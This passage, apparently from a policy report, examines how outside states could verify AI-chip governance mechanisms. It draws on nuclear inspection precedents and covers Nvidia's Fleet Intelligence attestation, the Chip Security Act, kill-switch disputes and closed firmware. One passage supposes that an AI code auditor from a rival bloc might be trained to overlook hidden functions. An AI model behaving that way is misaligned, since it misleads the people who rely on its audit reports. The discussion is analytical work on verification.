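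In autumn 2012 they tested the instrument on plutonium samples at Dounreay in Scotland, with inspectors from the European nuclear agency Euratom present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standard samples. It worked in the laboratory, but they still regarded it as a research tool that would be hard to use in a real inspection.

The two countries also practised inspections between two invented states, "Torland", which had nuclear weapons, and "Luvania", which did not. In exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009, the British played the inspectors. In December 2010 the countries swapped roles, and Norwegian inspectors visited a site at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

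The 2010 visit went badly, and the inspectors left with an incomplete picture of what the site did. The hosts had orders to put security first and to answer requests without volunteering help. They withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon containers were made, so the inspectors could not judge whether the seals would work or identify routes by which somebody might remove nuclear material. Fire and explosives rules also limited the inspectors' time and made it harder for them to talk to each other.

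Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures before any visit and design their equipment jointly, starting from a thorough specification. All parties would have to be satisfied that the equipment did its agreed tasks "and nothing else", which B also requires of A's chips. The two countries also distinguished trust from confidence, since a state can trust its partner and still have little confidence that it would notice if the partner cheated. If C relies on the rivalry between A and B, it has only trust, based on a belief about their motives. C would need its own evidence to have confidence.

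Twelve states without nuclear weapons also attended a workshop held by the initiative in 2011, and students from Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in six later exercises. The exercises show that a state without nuclear weapons can help design the inspection, but Norway and the United Kingdom are allies, and Norway brought experts from its own nuclear and defence institutes. Hostile states might not cooperate as readily, and a state without such institutes might not be able to contribute as much.

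### Sharing data from the test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions, must serve many states that have few analysts. Its network will have 337 facilities when complete, including stations that detect seismic waves, underwater sound and radioactive particles. According to CTBTO, a centre in Vienna analyses the data and sends the raw measurements and the results to national data centres. Each government can then decide for itself whether a suspicious event was a nuclear test.

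Some governments could not use the data without help. CTBTO provides a software package called "NDC in a box" and helps to install it. CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a larger programme, started in 2022, to give states secure accounts and training. Some of the poorest, landlocked and small island states also receive equipment. Analysts from Bolivia, Ethiopia, Malaysia, Yemen and eight other countries attended one of its courses in 2024.

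C could use a similar service for chips. A central laboratory would publish its pictures, code and test results, and software for checking them. C's few engineers could then repeat selected parts of the analysis without a microscope.

### Where the comparison fails

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through many countries, so a state that doubts one station's readings can check several others. A hidden function in a chip does nothing until someone triggers it, and only the laboratory that has the chip can take electron microscope images of it. A state that cannot audit the chip itself would have to trust that the images came from a real device of the kind it bought. A second laboratory cannot repeat the measurement on the same chip, because the microscopy destroys it. At best, two laboratories could examine different chips from the same random sample.

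Nuclear inspectors also have better standards for judging what they measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms-control verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI systems have no equivalent. Chips fall somewhere in between, because an examiner can measure a transistor but needs the agreed design to judge whether it belongs there. Every new chip or firmware version also needs another audit, whereas plutonium isotopes stay the same from one treaty to the next.

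Chips are easier to verify than warheads in one respect, because A and B can publish the whole design of a guarantee processor's logic without helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. Norway could not see a warhead's design without breaking the rules against spreading nuclear weapons.

### Ways to share an audit

C could combine several kinds of outside help, each of which leaves it relying on somebody else.

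| Remedy | What C gains | What C still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or international laboratory | Equipment and specialists it could not afford alone | The laboratory's staff and whoever pays them |
| Seconded inspectors | Its own witnesses, who also gain experience | That the host shows them everything relevant |
| Published audit data | Evidence that anyone can recheck, even years later | That the data came from a real device |
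| Independent academic teams | Examiners who can publish without a government's permission | That somebody funds them and they examine the right parts |
| AI-assisted review | A fast, cheap search of the code | Whoever trained the AI |

Pooling helps most with sampling. If A has altered ten of C's 1,000 devices, C needs a sample of about 260 for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 20 states with 1,000 devices each pooled their stocks, and A had altered 1% of the total, they would need a sample of only about 297, or 15 from each state. At the pace of the Bochum team's 28 nm test, photographing 297 guarantee processors would take about five years with one microscope, or six months with ten.

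But if A had altered only C's ten devices, the same sample of 297 from the pool would have a 14% chance of including any of them. Pooling therefore protects C properly only if the 20 states also receive their devices by random draw.

Deciding who would run the laboratory is harder. Aarne and Petrie propose an international body whose staff would come from member states or work under their observation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) similarly suggests an international AI agency that would monitor and inspect. It also reports that the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because it feared losing trade secrets. Chipmakers could raise the same objection.

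*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware, along with one data centre that all parties have verified and that can process data without revealing it. This would reduce the amount that needs auditing. Twenty small states could inspect one data centre together much more easily than they could inspect all of them.

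Seconded inspectors would help C only if C could send one. For the factories, Aarne and Petrie give the example of having one person from each major bloc on site at all times, which would leave C out. States outside the blocs could share a seat and take turns filling it. They would also need to agree in advance on what their inspector could see, or the visit might go like the one in 2010.

Academic teams could add checks that no government controls. Aarne and Petrie want a programme that gives security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack. Universities could also let others recheck their work by publishing their images and software, as the Bochum team did. A state without its own laboratory could pay a foreign university to examine a single question, such as whether a chip's count depends on who owns it.

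A state with few engineers, such as C, might use AI to audit the code, but it would probably have to use a system from one of the blocs. A's AI might have been trained to overlook A's functions. Asking B's AI as well would not help if both blocs wanted the function to stay. C could run an AI system with published weights on its own computers, which would keep C's questions private but would not reveal how the developer trained the system. C could also test the AI by planting hidden functions in sample code, but an AI trained to ignore one particular pattern could still pass.

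C should therefore use AI mainly for work it can check. If an AI points to a suspicious line of code, an engineer can read that line. If an AI writes a formal proof, C can check the proof automatically in the usual way, whoever made the AI. If an AI reports only that it found nothing, C has to trust the result.

### What governments outside the two leading powers are doing

Some governments hope to avoid this dependence by producing more technology themselves. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) reports that strategies in South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union generally treat reliance on others as a weakness and favour building every layer of AI at home, but it considers complete self-reliance unachievable. Brookings expects five US companies alone to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and thinks no coalition of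 middle powers could match that.

Auditing chips costs far less than building an industry to make them. The highest budget for the flexHEG roadmap, $100 million, is one seven-thousandth of that spending, and it covers designing the first parts as well as studying them. A group of middle powers could plausibly afford a shared audit laboratory even if it could never afford to make its own advanced chips.

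Other governments are relying on the United States. Malaysia's deputy trade minister said the country would comply with US rules, and the government has told data centres with advanced chips to follow them, The Rakyat Post reports. Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, has 24 members, according to The National (2026). The Emirati company G42 has offered its monitoring framework as a model for the group's members, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. The framework monitors how countries use the technology, which may reassure the seller but gives the buyer no information about what is inside the chips.

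These ties also affect who could serve as a neutral examiner. B might reject even a well-equipped laboratory in a Pax Silica country, and A might reject one in a country that depends on B. The shared laboratory may therefore need at least two sites, with each state choosing which one examines its devices.

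## What current chip-tracking tools and bills let outsiders check

Malaysia had to ask the United States who had bought the advanced chips in Malaysian data centres. Nvidia now has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that could provide part of that information, and a bill in Congress would require chipmakers to track exported chips. Both mainly serve the selling side. A buyer also needs to know what the tracking software reports and whether the chip itself does anything else.

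### How Fleet Intelligence works

Fleet Intelligence monitors large numbers of data-centre GPUs. When Nvidia introduced it in December 2025, Nvidia described an optional service that operators would install themselves to find faults, overheating and wasted capacity. TRT World reported the same month that the company had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location with it. The service became generally available, free of charge, in May 2026, as Nvidia (2026) announced. It works roughly as follows:

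1. The operator installs a program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads the GPUs' temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
2. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent requests an attestation from each GPU. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware with a key that Nvidia has certified.
3. Nvidia's attestation service compares the measurements with values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware, and returns "pass" or "fail".
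4. To estimate location, Nvidia's servers time their exchanges with the chip.

Suppose a chip's owner says it is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur times the chip's replies. The Chinese mainland is about 2,000 kilometres away, so a round trip would take more than 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out the mainland, but the chip could still be in Singapore or Bangkok, which are both within 1,500 kilometres. A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby because the owner can't shorten the minimum travel time. A slow reply may only mean that the network is slow or that the owner added delay.

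Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a Reuters report that network timing can indicate which country a chip is running in. That is plausible for large or distant countries. But many Malaysian data centres are in Johor, which is separated from Singapore by a strait only about a kilometre wide. Light crosses the strait in about three millionths of a second, far less than the ordinary variation in network delays.

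The signature stops an ordinary computer in Malaysia from answering in place of a chip in China, unless somebody has extracted the chip's key. Nvidia's *DEB Installation* states that the agent supports attestation only on the Blackwell generation and newer. It also excludes GPUs in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the agent runs without attestation, so an owner who controls the server could falsify the agent's reports. The lack of attestation on Hopper may be a limit of the product rather than the chips, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of timed, signed replies on H100s.

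### From an option to a requirement

In November 2026 Nvidia began to require the Fleet Intelligence tool from new cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool from "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. They would use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls.

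Nvidia said the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and that its staff would keep visiting customers' sites. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia did not give a start date or say exactly how an audit would check location.

Attestation could make such visits more reliable by exposing replica servers that an inspector who counts cabinets might accept. A box without a genuine GPU could not sign a fresh random number. In a March 2026 case, US prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used replica servers to deceive inspectors. According to Exame, the prosecutors said an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that about $510 million worth had gone to China within a few weeks in 2025. No court had ruled on these allegations.

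The tool reports only on chips whose owners run the agent, though, and a smuggler can choose not to run it. BIS would have to compare the list of reporting chips with Nvidia's sales records and ask about the missing ones, some of which would be in storage or broken.

### What a customer can read and test

Nvidia (2026) has published the agent's source code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and redistribute it, and had released version 0.3.4 by 3 March. It has also published a separate client program and a description of the service's interface. A customer can compile the agent, run it and save sample output on the server to see what it collects. Nvidia's *Usage* lists commands for doing some of this locally. A competent customer can therefore check Nvidia's claim that the agent only reads data and never changes a setting.

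The customer can check much less of the software and hardware beneath the agent. The agent needs a separate GPU management program, which Nvidia lists among its open-source tools, but the package that the installation instructions require has "proprietary" in its name. Beneath that program are the GPU's firmware, which is largely closed, and its circuits. The customer can read the agent's code to see what it does with a temperature reading, but not to see how the GPU produced the reading.

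Customers also cannot confirm what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia. Nvidia says it will use anonymous fault data from all installations to predict failures. Tom's Hardware reports that the company does not automatically receive location data from every customer. Both statements may be true, but customers cannot confirm from the agent's code how the cloud service calculates a location, how long it keeps the result or who sees it.

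A "pass" in the attestation check shows only that the GPU's measured firmware matches Nvidia's records. The check can reveal tampering by a thief or a dishonest reseller, but it doesn't protect the customer against Nvidia, which wrote the firmware, certified the key and supplied the reference values. Intel describes a joint arrangement in which Intel has its own verification service, but Nvidia's service still checks the GPU against values that Nvidia stores.

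Someone could also hide messages in the detailed readings, for example in the last digit of each temperature. Nvidia calls the data "customer managed and customizable", so a cautious customer might round temperatures to whole degrees before sending them. A chip's identity and location should be enough for an export audit, and the audit rules could require only those.

### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

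In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported. The H20 is a Hopper chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. The agency based its public case on what it said these experts had revealed and did not demonstrate a shutdown.

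In August, Nvidia replied in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denied that its GPUs contained any of the three. It argued that hackers would exploit a built-in switch, and that a phone's remote-wipe function is no precedent because the phone's user controls it. It also called for "independent validation" of products, but it named nobody who had independently examined the H20 and offered no source code, circuit layouts or test results. A dishonest seller could have written everything in it, so it would have given B no way to check the denial.

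The post also cited the Clipper chip, saying that its flaws could have let malicious parties tamper with the system. But Blaze found that users could escape government access, which is better evidence that owners might evade a governance mechanism than that strangers could take control of it. Nvidia's warning about a single point of failure is stronger, since a thief with the only key to a shutdown function could disable many chips at once.

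The dispute was partly over what counts as a tracking capability. James Petrie told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. With suitable software, such a chip can answer a timed challenge without any hidden circuit. It would be reasonable for the regulator to call that a tracking capability, and for Nvidia to reply that nothing happens until the owner installs the software and connects the server. When Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence four months later, it repeated that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology". The two sides had not agreed on a list of permitted functions that could be used to test either claim.

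### What inspection could have settled

Proving that a chip has a remote shutdown command is easier than proving that it has none. If the regulator had known a message that shut down an H20, it could have proved its accusation by sending that message to a chip once in front of neutral witnesses. Nvidia had no equally simple test to disprove the accusation, because a chip that keeps running after a billion different messages might still shut down when it receives another.

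Engineers from both sides could have narrowed the dispute within weeks by running randomly chosen H20 servers in a closed laboratory and recording all outgoing traffic. This would have shown whether the servers tried to report their location in ordinary use. If the servers had also run for months without an outside connection, that would have shown they didn't need frequent permission to operate. Neither test would have ruled out a dormant function, a date-based shutdown or a message hidden in legitimate traffic.

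To go further, Nvidia would have had to show the inspectors the source code for the GPU's many small processors and let them rebuild the binaries. This would probably not have ended the argument in 2025, since Huawei and its British reviewers needed eight years to produce their first eight matching builds. Any later firmware would also have needed a new inspection.

The circuits would still have needed checking, and one electron microscope would need years to photograph a chip as large as the H20. A joint inspection could have settled most of the question about routine location reports, but it could not have proved that the silicon had no kill switch.

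### The Chip Security Act

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, chipmakers would have to keep track of where their advanced AI processors are and alert the government when they suspect that a prohibited user has obtained some. It does not prescribe a single technology. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, lists three permitted methods, which differ greatly in what the buyer has to accept:

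| Method | What the government relies on | What the buyer would want to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | The company's honesty and its fear of punishment | The wording of the statement |
| Site inspection | What inspectors can see and identify during the visit | The inspectors' equipment and access |
| Signal from the chip | The chip's key, the timing and the servers | The tracking code, the chip and the data it sends |

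MIT Technology Review considers the signal the hardest method to evade. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September 2026 that the signal was also the cheapest. It is the only one of the three methods that depends on the chip's own behaviour, so it gives the buyer the most to audit.

The bill's deadline would leave practically no time for an outside review of the code, even if everything goes well. Transformer gives the deadline as 180 days after enactment and cites an estimate that a working system could take as little as six months. Changing a chip's architecture typically takes two to three years, so an early system would have to use functions that existing chips already have. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply, but they never put this in writing. An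 industry association has called the requirements potentially unworkable.

Location tracking need not reveal a customer's workloads, as Transformer notes of the timing method. But a legal duty to track chips protects the buyer only if it comes with limits. B would want the final law to specify whether outsiders may read the tracking code, who may audit the records, and which data a chipmaker may collect besides identity and location. If regulators settled those points later, B would have to accept tracking before knowing its limits.

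The bill itself would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. But it leaves room for further security measures, including remote kill switches, according to an August 2025 press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

By late November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, said he would work to keep such provisions in the final bill, while the Trump administration had not endorsed them. In early December, lawmakers were still pressing to include them, and the tracking requirement was not yet law.

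### Foster's operating licences

Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter system in 2027, in which advanced processors would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. This resembles the firmware licensing that Petrie proposed in 2024.

If the US government alone issued the licences, it could shut down a data centre in another country by refusing to renew them. It would then openly hold the power that China alleged in 2025. Publishing the code would let that country confirm that the chip checks only the licence and treats every country alike, but the country would be no less dependent on the next renewal. Requiring several states to sign each licence would reduce that dependence and the danger of a stolen key. US lawmakers have little reason to give a rival such a role in an export-control law, so this protection is more likely to come from a treaty.

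### Which links outsiders can check

The table compares Fleet Intelligence with the two legislative proposals at each of the six links between an agreement and the physical chip.

| Link | Fleet Intelligence | Chip Security Act | Foster's licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Nvidia has announced who must use it and why | A public law, if Congress passes it | A public outline, with the bill still to come |
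| Specification | Nvidia has published the service's interface but not the exact location method for audits | Several methods allowed; technical details depend on the choice | Would have to define who issues licences and what happens when one expires |
| Source code | Open for the agent; largely closed for the GPU's firmware | Matters mainly for the signal method | Outsiders would need to read the code that checks licences |
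| Binary | A customer can compile the agent but not the GPU's firmware | Depends on the software chosen | Outsiders would need a reproducible build |
| Running device | Blackwell and newer GPUs attest to Nvidia; Hopper GPUs do not | A signal needs attestation to prove which chip replied | Would need secure boot, so that owners could not remove the check |
| Silicon | Attestation assumes sound circuits | A site visit can count chips but not verify their circuits | A published licence check would not rule out another switch in the circuits |

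The gap in the location method would be the cheapest of these to close. Transformer cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If Nvidia published its method and let governments run some of the servers, Malaysia could check the location of participating chips itself, but it would still need sales records to find the others.

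## Why chipmakers keep firmware closed, and what they have opened

Nvidia publishes the code of its Fleet Intelligence agent but keeps most of the GPU firmware beneath it closed. Chipmakers have separate reasons to resist governance mechanisms and to resist publishing firmware. Publishing the firmware would ease some of these concerns and worsen others.

### Objections to having a mechanism

On 3 March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members include Nvidia, published a statement by its chief executive, John Neuffer, opposing the Chip Security Act (SIA, 2026). Neuffer said that SIA's members obey export controls and oppose smuggling, but could not support "blanket mandates" for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips. He warned that rushing to require such mechanisms by law could damage trust abroad in American chips. He offered to discuss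 other approaches with Congress but named none.

Neuffer objected to a legal duty to add the mechanism. He didn't mention source code, trade secrets or outside audits, so his statement is not an argument against publishing a mechanism's design. If anything, his complaint that the features are untested is a reason to let outsiders test them. That complaint is also weaker now than in March, since Nvidia says its own tool is already widely used. Wide use doesn't show how well the tool would withstand a determined smuggler, though.

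In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association, predicts that Chinese companies would advertise their chips to foreign buyers as "tracking-free". He also worries that a later version of the bill raises the possibility of checking workloads as well as location. He would rather give BIS more money and staff to enforce existing export controls.

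Flynn gives no figures for lost sales, but his fear of them is plausible, because Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about tracking. He calls foreign doubts about American technology unfounded, and publishing the firmware would help buyers check that claim. He also mentions countries that want to replace American software with open-source alternatives, which suggests that openness could win back some customers, but it would not satisfy buyers who object to any reporting to Washington.

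The industry is divided. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that GeoComply and other companies signed a letter in favour of the bill. GeoComply's business is checking locations, so, like the chipmakers, it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

### What a chipmaker risks by publishing

The most obvious risk of publishing firmware is exposing trade secrets. The code that starts a processor sets up its memory, switches on its parts in the right order and works around known faults, so a competitor could learn from it how the chip works inside. TechPowerUp makes this point about AMD's processors, and quotes AMD engineers who said that delays in getting approval had held up the release of some start-up code.

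Some of the code may also belong to other companies. Petrie and Aarne note that an accelerator's components come from several manufacturers. If a chipmaker licensed a component together with its firmware, it would need the supplier's permission to publish that firmware or have to write its own.

A chipmaker may also fear that outsiders will find embarrassing flaws. Such flaws are a commercial risk as well as a security risk, because a flaw in permanent code may force the company to either replace chips or leave customers exposed.

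Neither Neuffer nor Flynn mentions liability, but a mechanism that can stop a chip creates a legal risk for the chipmaker. Suppose a counting error halted state B's 10,000 chips for a day. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the lost computing time would be worth $480,000, and B might demand more for a ruined training run. Publishing the code would make it easier for B to prove who made the mistake. This gives the chipmaker a reason to keep the code secret, but regulators should give that reason little weight.

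### Opening everything or adding a small processor

The chipmaker could publish all the firmware on the accelerator, or somebody could add a small open guarantee processor and treat the accelerator as a black box.

| Reason to refuse | If the maker opens all the firmware | If somebody adds a small open processor |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Strong, because the code describes the chip's inner workings | Weak, because the maker need only describe the connections the processor uses |
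| Suppliers' code | Strong until the suppliers agree or the maker replaces their code | Weak, because designers can start from open components |
| Exposed flaws | Fairly strong, especially for code that nobody can patch | Weak for the accelerator, whose firmware stays closed |
| Liability | Strong if the mechanism can halt the chip | Equally strong, though the processor's supplier might share the blame |
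| Cost and delay | Strong, because lawyers and engineers must clear a large amount of code | Strong for a built-in processor, less so for one added later |
| Loss of foreign buyers | Strong, though buyers could at least check the code | Strong, with the same advantage for the part that checks the rules |

Liability, cost and foreign sales remain serious concerns even with the small processor. But a closed mechanism would raise the same concerns, so they are reasons to oppose any mechanism rather than to keep its design secret. Once a government decides to require one, the commercial case for hiding the guarantee processor's code is weak.

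The small processor would still need help from the accelerator's maker in at least three ways:

- **Interfaces.** Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read the accelerator's memory directly. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, however, its confidential-computing mode blocked such access, and they thought Nvidia might have to change this. The maker would also have to keep the interface stable, or an ordinary driver update could leave the guarantee processor unable to read anything.
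- **Keys.** The guarantee processor needs to know that it is connected to a genuine accelerator of the declared type. The accelerator can attest to this, but only with a key that its maker has certified.
- **Signed firmware.** If designers want to reuse a processor already on the accelerator, secure boot will reject their code unless the manufacturer signs it.

A manufacturer other than Nvidia could sign the code; a maker of network cards, for example, could sign code for its own card. Petrie and Aarne also mention that Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to put small processors into high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator needs. If they succeed, a memory company might be able to supply a guarantee processor that works with several brands of AI chip.

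### Nvidia's open driver and closed firmware

Nvidia has opened part of its driver, the software that lets a server's operating system use the GPU. In May 2022 it first published the source code of its Linux kernel modules, the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system's core (Armstrong, 2024, *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*). That release was mainly for data-centre GPUs. By July 2024 Nvidia considered the open modules at least as fast as the closed ones, and it made them the default from driver version R560.

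Nvidia says customers must use the open modules on Blackwell and later chips. Owners of Hopper chips can choose either kind, but confidential computing works only with the open modules. Nvidia publishes the code with every driver release, under licences that let others change and redistribute it. B could therefore read this part of the driver and compile its own copy.

The modules run on the server's main processor, but B also needs to know what happens inside the GPU, where the GPU System Processor (GSP) handles start-up and management. Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* explains that the GSP can take over tasks the driver traditionally performed, which can improve performance because the GSP has quicker access to the hardware. Nvidia ships the GSP's firmware with the driver as compiled binary files. When it added these to Linux's shared firmware collection, the files for three generations of consumer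 graphics cards took up 62 megabytes, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. AMD's folder held 80 megabytes of firmware files for more than a decade of its GPUs, including its Instinct AI accelerators.

The open driver and the closed firmware may be connected. In *Open Source?*, posted on the Linux news site LWN, the pseudonymous reader cypherpunks2 (2025) argued that moving the low-level code onto the GSP let Nvidia open the driver without revealing anything new about the GPU, and that Nvidia gained easier maintenance and better bug reports. The reader offers no inside evidence, but the explanation fits the fact that the open modules work only on chip generations that have a GSP. It is also compatible with Nvidia's point about performance.

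If the reader is right, the amount of published code is a poor measure of how much B can check. A chipmaker can publish more of its driver each year while moving the functions that matter most to B into a file that B cannot read. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified the security logic on the GPU's small processors, but B can't rely on that proof unless it can check it against the code.

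### AMD's start-up code

AMD has gone further with its server and desktop CPUs, which have traditionally started up using AGESA, a closed binary that AMD gives to motherboard makers. In 2023 it published an early version of openSIL, an open replacement. Phoronix's *AMD Reveals Latest Plans For Open-Source openSIL With Replacing AGESA* (2024) reports that AMD planned to have openSIL ready for production with its Zen 6 generation, and to publish each new platform's code one quarter after the hardware went on sale.

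IT-Online's *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (2026) reported that the first Zen 6 server processors, 6th Gen EPYC, became generally available in November 2026. NewsBreak's *AMD openSIL Achieves Its Production Goal With 6th Gen EPYC "Venice"* says openSIL reached its production goal with these processors, although AMD did not mention it in the launch announcement. If AMD keeps to the 2024 plan, it should publish the source code around February 2027. Desktop and laptop versions are due in the first half of 2027, according to Mujtaba's *AMD Confirms openSIL Support For Zen 6 Ryzen "Medusa" CPUs*.

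Outsiders have already used the early code. The NLnet Foundation funded the Polish company 3mdeb, which develops Dasharo, to adapt openSIL to ordinary circuit boards. 3mdeb had planned to start with desktop chips but started with a Gigabyte server board because AMD released the server code much earlier, according to the company's *New adventure* (2026). Coreboot, an open-source firmware project, added support for that board to its main version in its autumn release, according to Phoronix's *Coreboot 26.09 Released With Framework Laptop 12 Support, AI Review Comment Policy*.

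The desktop version followed on 30 July 2026. *First open-source firmware for AM5 officially launches* (Klotz 2026) describes 3mdeb as the first company to produce open firmware for AMD's current desktop platform. The firmware contains 79.1% less closed code than the board maker's own, according to Linux Stans' *AMD Ryzen Gets Open-Source Firmware, Finally*. But it runs on only one board with one family of processors, because that is the family whose code AMD had published.

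That is progress, but about a fifth of the closed code remains, and a hidden function could fit in a small part of it. Buyers may not receive open firmware either. For example, AMI (2026) supports the new EPYC processors in Aptio V, its commercial firmware, and a server maker that uses it need not give customers the source code. OpenSIL starts the server's main processor, not the accelerator, so even a fully open version would leave B's main question about the AI chips unanswered.

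### Review without publication

A chipmaker that refuses to publish its firmware could still let outsiders read the code in confidence. In October 2023, the Open Compute Project, through which large data-centre owners and their suppliers share hardware designs, started a scheme for this called S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The manufacturer hires an approved security company and gives it the source code to check for flaws. The company sends the full results to the manufacturer, then publishes a short signed report that includes the firmware's hash and any serious problems that remain. A data-centre owner can compare that hash with the one its device attests to.

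The scheme protects trade secrets and saves each customer from paying for its own review. For B, it has the same limits as other certificates, because the reviewers look mainly for security flaws and the manufacturer chooses and pays them. B would want to choose some of the reviewers and have them compile the code to confirm that the published hash matches what they reviewed. Suppliers might accept this more readily than publishing their code, since the code would stay confidential.

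### What has persuaded chipmakers to open up

Chipmakers have been most willing to open security code that their largest customers value. TechPowerUp reported that AMD published the source code of Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which protects cloud customers' data from the cloud provider, and said this would let customers review it thoroughly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle offered services based on the technology. Microsoft and Google also helped create Caliptra, an open root of trust that AMD and Nvidia support. These cases don't prove that customers forced chipmakers to open the code.

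Government purchasing can have a similar effect. Huawei let British reviewers read its source code because it wanted to keep selling to British networks. A state that buys only 1,000 chips has little leverage, but a group of states could make the same audit a condition of all their orders. They could start with the guarantee processor, since a chipmaker has few good commercial reasons to keep it closed.

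Export policy has moved Nvidia towards tracking chips, but there is little sign that it has made the company more open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that security mechanisms could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries. In March 2026, after prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro, the bill's lead sponsors asked the commerce secretary to start applying some of its provisions without waiting for Congress, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026).

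In early October Nvidia was calling the diversion of chips "a drop in the ocean", Infobae reports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer that US authorities are investigating over alleged smuggling. (Megaspeed says it complies with export laws.) On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. The timing suggests that political pressure played a part, but Nvidia conceded only more reporting by its customers and kept the GPU's firmware closed.

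Governments could apply the same pressure through export licences, by allowing larger shipments of chips if the buyer can read and rebuild the governance firmware. That would give the chipmaker a commercial reason to publish the firmware, and would partly address Flynn's worry about foreign trust. But the seller's government would have to want buyers to be able to check the firmware, and so far US lawmakers have been more concerned with finding smuggled chips.

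Third parties can also add parts without waiting for the chipmaker. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's management module, a plug-in board that already monitors power use. Nvidia's version for the NVL72 rack is about 10% smaller than the industry standard but has the same electrical connections. The module is easier to replace than a network card and matters less for performance, but it is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings. The module's readings would also come from a closed accelerator. Another third party, 3mdeb, used outside funding and a small team to open a desktop board's firmware before AMD had a production version ready, but only for the processors whose code AMD had chosen to release.
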